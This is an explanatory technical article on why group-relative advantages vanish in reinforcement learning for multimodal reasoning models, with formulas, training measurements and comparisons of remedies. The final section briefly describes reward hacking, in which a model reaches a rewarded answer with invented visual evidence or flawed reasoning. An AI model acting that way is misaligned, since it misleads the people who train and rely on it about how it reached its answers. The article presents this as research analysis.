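# Advantage vanishing in reinforcement learning for multimodal reasoning models: memorised answers, reward hacking and low-quality questions

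## What is a group advantage, and when does it become zero?

Advantage vanishing is a loss of training signal in a common method for teaching AI models to reason. The model answers the same question several times, a program marks each answer right or wrong, and training strengthens the answers that scored above the group's average. If every answer gets the same mark, none scores above the average, and the model learns nothing from the question. *VL-Rethinker* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) described this problem for models that work from pictures as well as text and called it "vanishing advantages". Other papers describe the same problem with the terms "zero-variance prompts", "silent groups" and "degenerate groups".

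### Models, rollouts and checkers

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. For example, given a geometry diagram and a question about it, the model writes some reasoning and then a final answer.

The model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every position it computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can produce a different response each time. A rollout is one complete response, including the reasoning and the final answer. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and training changes this probability. Reinforcing a rollout means adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the rollout's tokens become more likely next time.

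Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores for its own attempts, called rollouts, and needs no worked solutions to copy. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the scores come from an automatic checker. For mathematics, the checker may compare the final answer with a reference answer from the training data; for code, it may run tests. The usual reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and *VL-Rethinker* uses this rule for questions with images. The reasoning before the final answer does not affect this reward. The model's pass rate on a question, written *p*, is the probability that the checker accepts one rollout.

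### One update, step by step

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) uses these ones and zeros to update the model. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for a text-only mathematics model. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second model of similar size to predict the reward, then judges whether each response did better or worse than predicted. GRPO replaces that prediction with the average reward of a group of rollouts sampled for the same question.

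A model might be shown a triangle with two angles labelled 65° and 75° and asked for the third. The reference answer is 40. With a group size *G* of 8, the model writes eight rollouts. Three end in 40 and five end in wrong answers (in one, for example, the model misreads 75 as 15 and gets 100). The checker returns 1 for each of the three correct rollouts and 0 for each of the other five.

The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375. Subtracting it leaves +0.625 for each correct rollout and −0.375 for each wrong one. The procedure then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread around their mean, which here is about 0.484. The results are the advantages: +1.29 for each correct rollout and −0.77 for each wrong one. In symbols, with *r*ᵢ for the reward of rollout *i*:

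*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage as its weight. The update raises a token's probability if its weight is positive and lowers it if negative, so a rollout becomes less likely if its reward fell below the group mean, as *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) explains. Clipping limits the gain from moving any token's probability far in one round. The advantages in a group always sum to zero; for example, three correct rollouts at 1.29 balance five wrong ones at −0.77. GRPO therefore relies only on comparisons within the group, and shifts probability from the wrong rollouts towards the right ones.

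A real training step does this for many questions at once and combines the results. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 rollouts per question. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives 8 or 16 as the conventional group size.

### Why a unanimous group gives zero

Suppose instead that all eight rollouts answer 40. This is an all-pass group. Every reward is 1, so the mean is 1 and each reward minus the mean is 0. In an all-fail group, every reward is 0, so the mean is 0 and each difference is again 0.

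The subtraction alone produces the zero, before any division. The standard deviation is also zero, so the division would be zero by zero, which is undefined. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that standard implementations set the advantages to zero in this case. Some versions of the formula add a tiny constant to the denominator, which also gives an advantage of zero.

Bay and Yearick explain that the model has no success to imitate if all eight attempts are wrong, and no failure to move away from if all eight are right. They also prove that, ignoring clipping and the penalty described below, the update from one question equals the group's standard deviation multiplied by a contrast between its correct and incorrect rollouts. With *k* correct rollouts out of *G*, that standard deviation is √(*k*(*G* − *k*))/*G*, which is largest when the group splits evenly and zero when *k* is 0 or *G*.

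From this point on, an all-pass group and an all-fail group look identical, because all eight advantages are zero in both. The zeros don't show whether the model solved the question or failed it, or which of several possible causes made the marks agree.

### How likely a zero is

The chance of a unanimous group follows from the pass rate. One rollout passes with probability *p*. The software draws the rollouts independently from the same model, so all *G* of them pass with probability *p* multiplied by itself *G* times, or *p*^*G*. Each rollout fails with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*G*. A group cannot do both, so the two chances add:

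probability of a zero-advantage group = *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*

| Pass rate *p* | *G* = 8 | *G* = 16 | *G* = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 0.8 or 0.2 | 16.8% | 2.8% | under 0.001% |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 43.0% | 18.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.95 or 0.05 | 66.3% | 44.0% | 3.8% |
| 0.99 or 0.01 | 92.3% | 85.1% | 52.6% |
| 0.999 or 0.001 | 99.2% | 98.4% | 93.8% |

The curve is a symmetrical U, lowest at *p* = 0.5. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive the same formula in *DRIFT* and use it to decide which questions to train on at full strength. They require at least 80% of groups to contain both right and wrong answers, which, with eight rollouts, holds for pass rates between about 0.18 and 0.82.

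The advantage can therefore be zero by chance or because the pass rate makes it certain. A question with a pass rate of 0.9 gives a unanimous group 43% of the time, and the next group for the same question may well be mixed. At a pass rate of exactly 0 or 1, every group is unanimous. Koyluoglu (2026) points out in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* that no method of choosing questions can create a signal where the pass rate is zero.

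The model's average accuracy is a poor predictor of how many groups have zero advantage. If every question in a training set has a pass rate of 0.5, average accuracy is 50% and fewer than 1% of groups are unanimous, meaning all correct or all incorrect. If half the questions instead have a pass rate of 0.99 and the other half 0.01, average accuracy is still 50%, but 92% of groups are unanimous and provide no training signal.

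### Why the loss grows as the model improves

Successful training raises pass rates, which eventually shrinks the training signal. When a question's pass rate is *p* = 0.5, almost every group is mixed. At 0.9, nearly half the groups are unanimous, and at 0.99, only about one in thirteen still provides a signal.

A model that starts out failing most of its questions may at first lose fewer groups as it improves, because a question whose pass rate climbs from 0.01 to 0.5 becomes far more informative. But if the set of questions stays fixed, the supply of these hard questions shrinks, and questions the model has learned to pass every time tend to stay that way. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, measured this for text-only models learning to call software tools. For most of training, if all of a question's rollouts passed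 in one run through the data, there was a better than 80% chance that they would all pass in the next. In tasks with several turns of conversation, the chance was above 90%.

*VL-Rethinker* reports the same drift for images and text. The share of questions with nonzero advantages fell steadily as its 72-billion-parameter model trained. Wang, Qu and colleagues attribute this to the model's answers being all right or all wrong on more questions. They say the effective batch, the number of examples that affect an update, shrinks as a result and makes training unstable.

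### What still acts on the model

A model can still change when the advantage is zero, because the GRPO objective in *DeepSeekMath* also includes a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning began. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this term as part of the standard GRPO implementation.

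*DeepSeekMath* works out what the two parts together do to a single token. Its weight in the update is

*A* + β × (reference model's probability / current model's probability − 1)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. With *A* at zero, only the second term remains. If training has doubled a token's probability, the ratio is 0.5 and the weight is −0.5β, which lowers the probability again. If training has halved it, the ratio is 2 and the weight is +β, which raises it. Either way the model moves back towards where it started. The force is weak: *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04, so a doubled token gets a weight of −0.02, against advantages of around 1 in a mixed group. At the very start of training the two models are identical and the term is zero as well.

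*Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits the penalty, and the objective printed in *VL-Rethinker* does not include it. Without the penalty, a unanimous group contributes nothing to the gradient.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) examined what the KL penalty does when advantages vanish. The experiment was text-only and used MATH, a collection of competition-style mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open model, generated 512 rollouts per problem, and 190 problems were kept on which the rollouts had either all passed or all failed. The paper compared training on these problems with training on all of MATH, tracking the average advantage, the KL divergence from the reference model and single-attempt accuracy. On the 190 problems, the advantages vanished and the penalty dominated the update. The paper concludes that such problems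 mainly keep the model close to the reference and do little to build ability.

The 512 rollouts make this a much stricter test than an ordinary group of eight. A problem with a pass rate of 0.99 has a 92% chance of passing all eight rollouts, but only about a 0.6% chance of passing all 512. The selection therefore removes nearly all the problems that are unanimous by luck, though one with a pass rate of 0.999 would still pass all 512 more often than not.

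The result follows almost directly from the algebra, so it is mainly useful for checking that no other part of a working training run supplies a signal. It comes from one small model. The formula is the same when the input includes an image, so there is little reason to expect a different outcome there. But the 190 problems include both solved and failed ones, and the experiment cannot show whether the two kinds behave differently.

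### Zero, small and noisy advantages

When rewards are 0 or 1 and advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation, a nonzero advantage is never tiny. In a group of eight, its magnitude is at least 0.38. Its reliability, however, varies a good deal. For a question with a pass rate of 0.1, a group of eight contains no correct rollout 43% of the time, exactly one 38% of the time and exactly two 15% of the time. A single correct rollout gets an advantage of 2.65, while each of two correct rollouts gets 1.73, although the question and the model are the same.

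Group advantages are also systematically biased, because only mixed groups produce nonzero advantages, and on a hard question these groups have, on average, a higher share of correct rollouts than the pass rate. At a pass rate of 0.1, the average share in mixed groups of eight is about 0.18, so a correct answer looks less exceptional than it is. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) analyses the general case. The estimated advantage is too small for correct answers to hard questions and too large for correct answers to questions that are easy enough. For wrong answers, the pattern in the size of the advantage is reversed. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales the error but doesn't remove it.

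Still, correct rollouts in a noisy or biased group get higher advantages than incorrect ones. Averaging over many groups reduces the noise, but it cannot produce an update direction when all the advantages are zero.

Dividing by the standard deviation has its strongest effect on groups that are nearly unanimous, because their standard deviation is small and dividing by a small number gives a large one. The table shows this for groups of eight. Its last two columns give the factor that multiplies the contrast between right and wrong rollouts in Bay and Yearick's identity.

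| Correct out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Update factor with division | Update factor without division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none present | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0 | none present | 0 | 0 |

If the contrast is equal, a group with one correct rollout moves the model 44% as strongly as an evenly split group without the division, and 66% as strongly with it. The division therefore gives near-unanimous groups more relative influence, though never more than an evenly split group. The Dr. GRPO variant removes the division because the division tilts training towards very hard and very easy questions. Removing it changes only the weighting of mixed groups, so the top and bottom rows of the table stay at zero.

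The extra weight can also go to rollouts that are correct only by luck. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, calculate that a lone correct rollout in a group of sixteen gets an advantage of 3.87, against 1 in an evenly split group, and that a lucky guess gets the same weight as sound reasoning. The advantage of a minority rollout grows in size as the group approaches agreement, then drops to zero when agreement is complete. In a group of eight, one wrong rollout among seven correct ones receives −2.65, the largest negative advantage possible in a group of that size. If the checker had accepted that rollout too, all eight advantages would have been zero.

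## How often does it happen, and how far do general remedies help?

Published curves from multimodal training runs show that 40% to 60% of samples have no usable advantage at the start, and 60% to 90% have none later. Several methods reduce that share, whatever the reason the rewards were the same. Most of them raise benchmark scores by one to three points over plain GRPO, but in one case a much larger share of useful samples hardly changed the scores.

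### Measurements from training runs

Wang and colleagues report that in the *VL-Rethinker* run, the share of examples with a non-zero advantage fell steadily from about 40% at the start to below 20% after 256 gradient steps. The model was the largest version of Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model. Careless data is an unlikely explanation, because they had already removed trivial and uncheckable questions. They sampled eight rollouts per question. All eight will be correct or all eight wrong 80% of the time only if the question's pass rate is above about 0.97 or below about 0.03, so by then the model was answering most questions either almost always correctly or almost always incorrectly.

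In *Skywork R1V2*, Chris, Wei and colleagues (2025) report that the share of non-zero advantages fell from about 60% to under 40% in a 38-billion-parameter model trained on visual perception, science and abstract reasoning. This figure is harder to interpret because the reward adds a preference model's score to the right-or-wrong mark. Graded scores would seldom be identical across a whole group, so "non-zero" presumably means "not close to zero".

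The lowest figure comes from *VADE*, in which Hu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found that only around 10% of samples gave a signal late in standard GRPO training. They trained the 3-billion-parameter (3B) and 7-billion-parameter (7B) versions of Qwen2.5-VL for fifteen passes through about 8,500 questions on mathematics, charts and science. The repetition probably accounts for some of the loss of signal, since a model has often settled on an answer after practising a question a dozen times.

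Zhu, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Shuffle-R1*, plot a similar decline and call it "rollout silencing". Their curve counts rollouts that contribute a non-zero gradient, so it also drops when clipping cancels an update or a response runs past the length limit. The decline therefore overstates the number of unanimous groups by an unknown amount. They also found that accuracy converged early on easy questions and stayed low on hard ones, which suggests that all-pass and all-fail groups were both present.

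Text-only runs give a rough baseline for judging whether images make the problem worse. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines the advantage collapse rate as the share of groups in a batch whose rewards have a standard deviation below a tiny threshold, typically one millionth. GRPO already calculates this standard deviation, so measuring it requires no extra computation. Across six Qwen2.5 models learning mathematics, the average rate ranged from 28% for the largest to 45% for the smallest. Koyluoglu found that an untrained model, Qwen3-1.7B, got all eight attempts right or all eight wrong on 51.4% of 37,970 mathematics questions.

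| Run | Model | Questions | Share with a signal, early | Share with a signal, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | mathematics, science and others, with images | about 40% | under 20% |
| Chris and colleagues | Skywork R1V2, 38B | perception, science, abstract reasoning | about 60% | under 40% |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL, 3B or 7B | mathematics, charts, science | – | about 10% |
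| He and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 14B | text-only mathematics | 55–72%, averaged over training | |
| Koyluoglu | Qwen3-1.7B | text-only mathematics | 48.6%, before training | – |

These rows show that the problem is large in both settings, but not that images cause it, because the rows differ in model, data, length of training and what they count.

None of the three multimodal percentages separates all-pass from all-fail groups, a distinction that would help anyone trying to fix the problem. For one text-only model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, He and colleagues report that 24.8% of groups were all wrong and 15.2% all correct. All-correct groups can also be the more common kind. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) studied agents that operate phone apps and found that, after training, the collapse was most severe where the average reward was close to 1.

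A high collapse rate early in training is associated with poor final accuracy. Across 245 text-only configurations, He and colleagues found a correlation of −0.785 between the rate in the first 100 steps and the final score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. But the configurations differed in model size, problem difficulty and group size. A small model working on hard problems will have many unanimous groups and a low final score whether or not the first causes the second. The rate is a useful warning sign, but the remedies below are a better test of whether zero advantages themselves reduce accuracy.

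### Discarding and resampling

The simplest remedy is to discard groups whose rewards are all the same. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO developed on text, does this with dynamic sampling. It generates rollouts for more questions than it needs, discards these groups, and keeps generating until it has a full batch of groups with mixed rewards for each update.

The drawback is that the method discards rollouts from groups that aren't mixed. If a share *m* of groups is mixed, filling a batch takes 1/*m* times as many groups on average: 2.5 times at 40%, 5 times at 20%, and 10 times at the 10% that Hu and colleagues saw late in training. The method therefore needs more generation as the model improves. In their text-only comparison, He and colleagues found that DAPO used 54.4% of its rollouts and needed 1.8 times as much generation as GRPO, which matches the formula.

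That comparison also includes a version that drops unanimous groups without replacing them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 65.0 on MATH with GRPO, 67.1 with dropping alone and 68.3 with DAPO, each over three runs with a spread of about 1.5 points. The gain from dropping alone is a little surprising, because unanimous groups add nothing to the total gradient. However, dropping them reduces the number of examples in the average. If 60 of 100 groups have zero gradient, averaging over only the other 40 makes the step 2.5 times as large. Some of the gain from filtering may therefore come from the bigger step.

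Multimodal results for DAPO are mostly positive. Hu and colleagues used only DAPO's dynamic sampling and capped the extra generation at three times the normal amount. The average score across five benchmarks rose from 61.8 to 63.7 for the 7B model and from 55.6 to 58.5 for the 3B model. With GSPO, a relative of GRPO that applies clipping to whole responses instead of single tokens, the 7B model gained 1.8 points and the 3B model lost 0.9.

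### Replaying earlier rollouts

Generating new groups is expensive, so Wang and colleagues reuse old ones. Their method, selective sample replay, keeps a buffer of rollouts that had a non-zero advantage, each stored with its question and its advantage. When a batch contains too few useful rollouts, the method fills the gap from the buffer. It picks rollout *j* with probability

*P*(*j*) = |*A*ⱼ|^α / Σₖ |*A*ₖ|^α

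where the sum runs over everything in the buffer and α sets how strongly the choice favours large advantages. At α = 0 every stored rollout is equally likely. The buffer empties after every 1,024 questions, so replayed responses never come from a much older version of the model.

Which group of rollouts this favours depends on α. Take two groups of eight, one with a single correct answer and one split evenly. At α = 1, the lone correct rollout has a weight of 2.65, while each rollout in the even group has a weight of 1. The even group still has more weight in total, 8 against about 5.3. At α = 2 the two groups weigh the same, because the squared advantages in any mixed group add up to *G*. Above 2, the nearly unanimous group has more weight. Within any mixed group, half of the weight at α = 1 goes to the correct rollouts, however few there are, so a lone correct answer receives half of its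 group's replays even if it was a lucky guess.

Wang and colleagues tested each component separately on the 7B model with 16,000 questions. MathVision, MathVista and MathVerse test mathematics with pictures, MMMU-Pro covers many academic subjects, and EMMA tests reasoning that needs both image and text. The last column gives the simple average of the five scores.

| Training | MathVision | MathVista | MathVerse | MMMU-Pro | EMMA | Mean |
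|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 26.0 | 70.9 | 51.4 | 38.8 | 26.2 | 42.7 |
| GRPO, zero-advantage examples removed | 28.5 | 72.0 | 50.0 | 40.0 | 26.9 | 43.5 |
| GRPO with removal and replay | 29.8 | 72.4 | 53.2 | 40.9 | 29.5 | 45.2 |

Replay beats GRPO on all five benchmarks, by 2.5 points on average, and most of that gain comes from the replay itself rather than the filter. The filter alone lowered the MathVerse score. Newer models have overtaken these 2025 scores and the other multimodal scores in this section, but the gap between methods that start from the same model still matters.

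Chris and colleagues built a close copy, which they call the selective sample buffer, and their result casts more doubt on this line of work than any other. The buffer kept the share of effective samples above 60%, as intended, compared with under 40% without it. But the score on MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro, rose only from 73.4 to 73.6, and the score on MathVista stayed at 74.0. This gain is negligible, though the paper calls it a significant improvement.

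Chris and colleagues also report that using the buffer to prepare a filtered pool of questions in advance made early training over 10% more efficient, so the gain may be in speed rather than in the final score. For the released model, they trained only the adapter, a small network that connects the image encoder to the language model. With so few parameters to adjust, the run may have had little left to gain from a better signal. The share of non-zero advantages measures how much of the batch is in use, so accuracy still has to be measured separately.

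### Choosing questions before generating

If the trainer could predict which questions will produce groups with both right and wrong answers, it could train on those without generating rollouts for the others. The natural measure for this is the variance of a right-or-wrong reward, *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the pass rate. The variance is highest when *p* is one half.

Leng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MMR1*, estimate it by brute force. Their variance-aware sampling stops at regular intervals, generates fresh responses to every question in the training set, and scores each question as

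score = α · *P*(1 − *P*) + β · diversity

where *P* is the observed pass rate and the diversity term measures how much the responses differ in wording. Half of each batch then comes from questions drawn in proportion to this score and half from a uniform draw, so that no part of the data drops out entirely. In the main setting the trainer generates 32 responses per question at every refresh. With about 15,000 questions, that is some 480,000 rollouts each time, none of which trains the model directly.

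Leng and colleagues also prove that the expected improvement from one small update is at least proportional to the reward variance. They prove this for a simpler algorithm than GRPO, then extend it to GRPO. The result follows largely from their assumption that the squared gradient is at least a constant times the variance. The theorem covers progress on the question just practised, not on questions the model has never seen.

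The measured gain is small. A 3B model averaged 51.8 over five benchmarks with GRPO and 52.9 with variance-aware sampling. When the method's settings were varied one at a time, eleven of the fifteen distinct combinations scored below 51.8. Those runs used a cheaper configuration, so they may not be comparable with the main results. Even among themselves, though, their averages range from 50.9 to 52.3 without much pattern. Refreshing the sampling scores every 4 steps did worse than every 14 or 35, although fresher estimates should help, if anything. Using the variance term alone gave 51.2, about the same as using diversity alone (51.0). Differences of about a point look like noise in these runs, and the gain over GRPO is only 1.1 points.

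*VADE* avoids the repeated refreshes by learning from the rollouts that training produces anyway. For each question it keeps a running count of correct and incorrect rollouts, and treats the pass rate as uncertain, with a Beta distribution (a standard probability curve over values between 0 and 1) built from those counts. At each step it does the following:

1. It draws one plausible pass rate *p* for every question from that question's distribution. This is Thompson sampling, and it gives uncertain questions an occasional chance.
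2. It computes *p*(1 − *p*)² for each draw and trains on the questions with the highest values. This formula peaks at a pass rate of one third, so it leans towards harder questions than plain variance does.
3. It updates the counts. For a question it has just used, it shrinks the old counts to a fifth before adding the new results, because the update has changed the model's behaviour on that question. For the others it multiplies the counts by 0.999.

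The method adds the equivalent of one pass to the fifteen, because the algorithm starts by generating a group of rollouts for every question. Hu and colleagues are therefore not quite right to say that it adds no rollout computation, though it still needs far less than resampling.

| Model and algorithm | No remedy | DAPO's resampling | VADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GRPO | 61.8 | 63.7 | 64.8 |
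| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GSPO | 62.6 | 64.4 | 64.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, GRPO | 55.6 | 58.5 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, GSPO | 56.0 | 55.1 | 56.4 |

The scores are averages over MathVista, MathVerse, MathVision, ScienceQA (school science) and ChartQA (reading charts), with four evaluation runs each. VADE beats the unmodified algorithm in all four rows, by 0.4 to 2.9 points, and DAPO in three. In the ablation, on the 7B model with GRPO, the score fell by 1.1 points when plain variance replaced the lopsided formula, by 1.5 when the method always took the best average estimate instead of using random draws, and by 1.7 when it kept only the latest group. The worst variant scored 63.1, still above plain GRPO.

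Choosing questions with mixed rewards makes the gradient larger, which may change the best learning rate. This affects most of these comparisons, and Hu and colleagues used identical settings for every method. Koyluoglu instead tuned the learning rate separately for each method in ten batch configurations, 168 runs in all. This text-only study tested a similar sampler, which groups questions into nine bins by how often the untrained model solves them and learns which bins currently give mixed rewards. The sampler removed between 55% and 96% of unanimous groups and raised the best accuracy from 41.6% to 42.9%; the untrained model scored 37.5%. DAPO needed 2.1 times as many rollouts to match it. Choosing the questions once, before training, gave half to two thirds of the gain.

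This is the most careful test of selection so far. Ordinary training raised accuracy by 4.1 points, and using selection to remove most of the zero advantages added only another 1.3. Selection also takes clearly less compute than discarding.

### Re-pairing and reweighting rollouts

Like the methods above, *Shuffle-R1* chooses among questions, but it also chooses among the rollouts for each question. It generates sixteen, ranks them by advantage, and pairs the highest with the lowest, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. It keeps the four pairs with the greatest contrast and discards the other eight rollouts. If three of the sixteen are correct, three of the four remaining pairs contain one right and one wrong answer, and the fourth contains two wrong answers.

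The method then rebuilds the batch. It weights each pair by the sum of its two absolute advantages and draws eight smaller batches according to those weights. Pairs with a strong contrast can appear in several of these batches, so the model trains on them repeatedly, while pairs from unanimous groups have zero weight and are never drawn.

Zhu and colleagues trained on Geometry3K, a set of about 2,100 geometry problems with diagrams, and tested on held-out problems from the same source. The "other mathematics" column averages results from separate benchmarks.

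| Training | 3B, Geometry3K | 3B, other mathematics | 7B, Geometry3K | 7B, other mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 41.7 | 38.1 | 49.8 |
| GRPO | 42.6 | 46.7 | 52.6 | 53.1 |
| DAPO | 45.1 | 48.1 | 54.4 | 54.2 |
| Shuffle-R1 | 47.9 | 48.7 | 55.9 | 54.6 |

The method beat GRPO by 5.2 and 3.3 points on the training distribution and by 2.0 and 1.5 points elsewhere. The 3B model gained 0.1 points on HallusionBench, which tests whether a model reports things that aren't in the image. Total computing time rose by between 4% and 7.7%, but the method matched GRPO's accuracy in about half the steps.

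Sixteen rollouts are less likely to agree than eight, but the ablation on the 3B model shows that the extra rollouts alone don't explain the gain. Picking eight of the sixteen at random scored 43.5, against 46.2 for the pairing and 42.6 for GRPO. The model also needs the contrast between right and wrong answers. Keeping only the rollouts with the highest advantages gave 41.3. Keeping only those with the lowest, which trains the model only on what to avoid, gave 23.4, worse than no training at all.

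Prioritised advantage distillation, part of the training recipe for the vision-language model ReVisual-R1, is a simpler related method. It removes rollouts whose advantages are near zero or extreme outliers, then samples from the rest, favouring larger absolute values. Like replay, it reweights existing contrasts, but it uses only the current batch and keeps no memory of earlier ones.

### Pooling rewards over rewritten questions

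Share-GRPO creates several versions of a question with the same answer and pools the rewards across versions when it computes advantages. A group whose responses all earn the same reward can then become mixed, because the comparison includes responses to other wordings.

Suppose the model answers the original wording of a question correctly eight times out of eight and a rewritten version six times out of eight. If advantages are computed separately for each version, the original's rollouts all get zero and provide no training signal. If the two groups are pooled, fourteen of the sixteen rollouts are correct, so each correct one, including all eight for the original, gets an advantage of +0.38, and each wrong one gets −2.65.

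Rewriting a question and pooling the rewards across its versions adds new information, because the rewritten question is a new test of the model. But if the model passes every version or fails every version, the rewards are all the same and the pooled advantages are still zero.

### Creating a signal without any difference in rewards

Two text-only methods go further and give unanimous groups an advantage. RL-ZVP, by Le and colleagues (2025), reinforces the responses in an all-pass group and penalises those in an all-fail group. It sets the strength for each token using entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model was when it produced that token. The most uncertain tokens are reinforced most in all-pass groups and penalised least in all-fail groups. The lighter penalty lets the model keep exploring at those points.

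He et al. use invented rewards, which they call virtual samples. When the collapse rate in a batch exceeds a moving threshold, the method adds up to *G* of them to each unanimous group before computing the mean and standard deviation. The invented rewards are below 1 for an all-pass group and slightly above 0 for an all-fail group. They don't correspond to any responses and serve only to move the average away from the real rewards.

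With eight rollouts and a collapse rate of 40%, the formula adds six virtual rewards. In an all-pass group, these run from 6/7 down to 1/7 in steps of 1/7. The mean becomes 0.79 and the standard deviation 0.29, so each real rollout gets an advantage of +0.73. In an all-fail group, each gets −0.73. The method multiplies the virtual rewards for failed groups by 0.1, but dividing by the standard deviation cancels that factor. The method therefore pushes all responses in an all-pass group up equally and all responses in an all-fail group down equally, without comparing them with one another.

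The reported gains are the largest in this section. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 58.6 to 67.2 on MATH-500 over five runs. Treating only the all-wrong groups gave 63.2, and treating only the all-correct ones gave 60.8.

One reason for caution is the claim that the method cuts the collapse rate from 28–45% to 11–18%. Reinforcing every response to a question the model already answers correctly should make all-correct groups more common, yet their share fell from 15.2% to 4.2% when the method treated only those groups. The most likely explanation is that the count includes the virtual rewards, in which case the fall follows automatically from adding them and is not evidence about the model.

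The baseline is also a problem. Before any training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 86.3 on GSM8K, a test of grade-school arithmetic. It scored 65.3 after GRPO and 69.7 after GRPO with virtual samples. The 1.5B and 14B models show the same pattern. Something is wrong with a training run that lowers a mathematics model's score on simple arithmetic by 21 points, and the virtual samples may help partly by limiting that harm. The method needs to be tested against a GRPO baseline that trains properly, and on questions with images.

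### Where all of these methods stop

Every remedy here leaves the scoring of answers unchanged. The hardest cases are questions the model cannot answer, where the pass rate is zero, and questions it always passes because it has memorised the answers.

| Remedy | Pass rate of zero | Passed every time from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling (DAPO) | discarded after generation | discarded after generation |
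| Replay | never enters the buffer | never enters the buffer |
| Variance-aware sampling | chosen less often, still no signal | chosen less often, still no signal |
| VADE | retried fairly often, still no signal | rarely retried |
| Shuffle-R1 | zero weight | zero weight |
| Share-GRPO | a signal only if a rewritten version is sometimes solved | a signal only if a rewritten version sometimes fails |
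| RL-ZVP and virtual samples | every response pushed down | every response pushed up |

The samplers don't reliably avoid hopeless questions. In *MMR1*, a question with a pass rate of zero still gets a positive score if the responses are diverse. If the diversity measure runs from 0 to 1 and a question scores 0.8 on it, the main settings give the question 0.16 when the model always fails and 0.36 when it succeeds half the time, so the sampler would pick the hopeless question almost half as often as the ideal one. VADE also tends to retry failed questions, but because it draws its pass-rate estimates at random. After one group of eight failures, about 13% of draws put the pass rate between 0.2 and 0.5, where a question looks attractive, compared with about 0.2% after one group of eight successes. Retrying failures makes sense if the model may soon learn to solve them, but the retries are wasted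 if the recorded answer is wrong.

Penalising every response in a failed group creates a gradient, which selection cannot do. But lowering the probability of eight wrong answers doesn't identify the right one, and the freed probability may go to a correct solution or to another wrong one. Reinforcing every response in an all-pass group is harmful when the answers are memorised, because it strengthens recall along with any real reasoning.

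Mixed groups have the same problem. A model that guesses at random on a multiple-choice question with four options has a pass rate of 0.25. VADE's formula gives that question 95% of the maximum score, so the sampler ranks it among the best available. Because the rewards vary, training then reinforces the lucky guesses. VADE trained on ScienceQA, among other sets, and ScienceQA consists of multiple-choice questions.

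## Why can the same zero have several causes?

The checker records only whether a rollout passed or failed, not why. Eight identical marks can come from a model that has mastered the question, from one that has learned nothing about it, or from a question with a mistake in it, and each case needs a different fix.

### What the marks leave out

Suppose all eight rollouts answer 40 to the earlier question about a triangle with angles of 65° and 75°. The model may have read both angles and subtracted their sum from 180. It may have seen the question in earlier training and recalled the answer. Or it may have estimated the third angle from its appearance and then written a calculation to fit. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example of this last kind, in which a model answers a chart question correctly but invents the visual evidence, and still earns a high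 reward.

If all eight rollouts fail, the geometry may be too hard for the model, the reference answer may be wrong, or the diagram may be missing a label. The model may also have written "40 degrees" when the checker accepts only "40". *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) points out that a response can be right or wrong, and in the required format or not, and that three of these four combinations earn the same zero reward.

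| Cause | What the checker finds | What is true | Kind of remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastery | every answer matches | the model reasons soundly each time | retire the question or use a harder one |
| Memorised answer | every answer matches | the model recalls the answer from earlier training | remove the question, or alter it so that the answer changes |
| Rewarded flawed reasoning | every answer matches | the steps are wrong or invented | check the reasoning as well as the answer |
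| Question too hard | no answer matches | the question is sound, but the model can't solve it yet | give hints or easier steps, or return to it later |
| Defective question | no answer matches | the question is ambiguous or unanswerable, or the reference answer is wrong | correct the question or remove it |
| Faulty checker | no answer matches | the model's answers are right, but the checker rejects them | repair the checker |

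The causes can overlap. If a question leaked into earlier training with a wrong reference answer, the model may reproduce that answer every time, so the defective question produces an all-pass group. Some unanimous groups arise by chance rather than from any of these causes.

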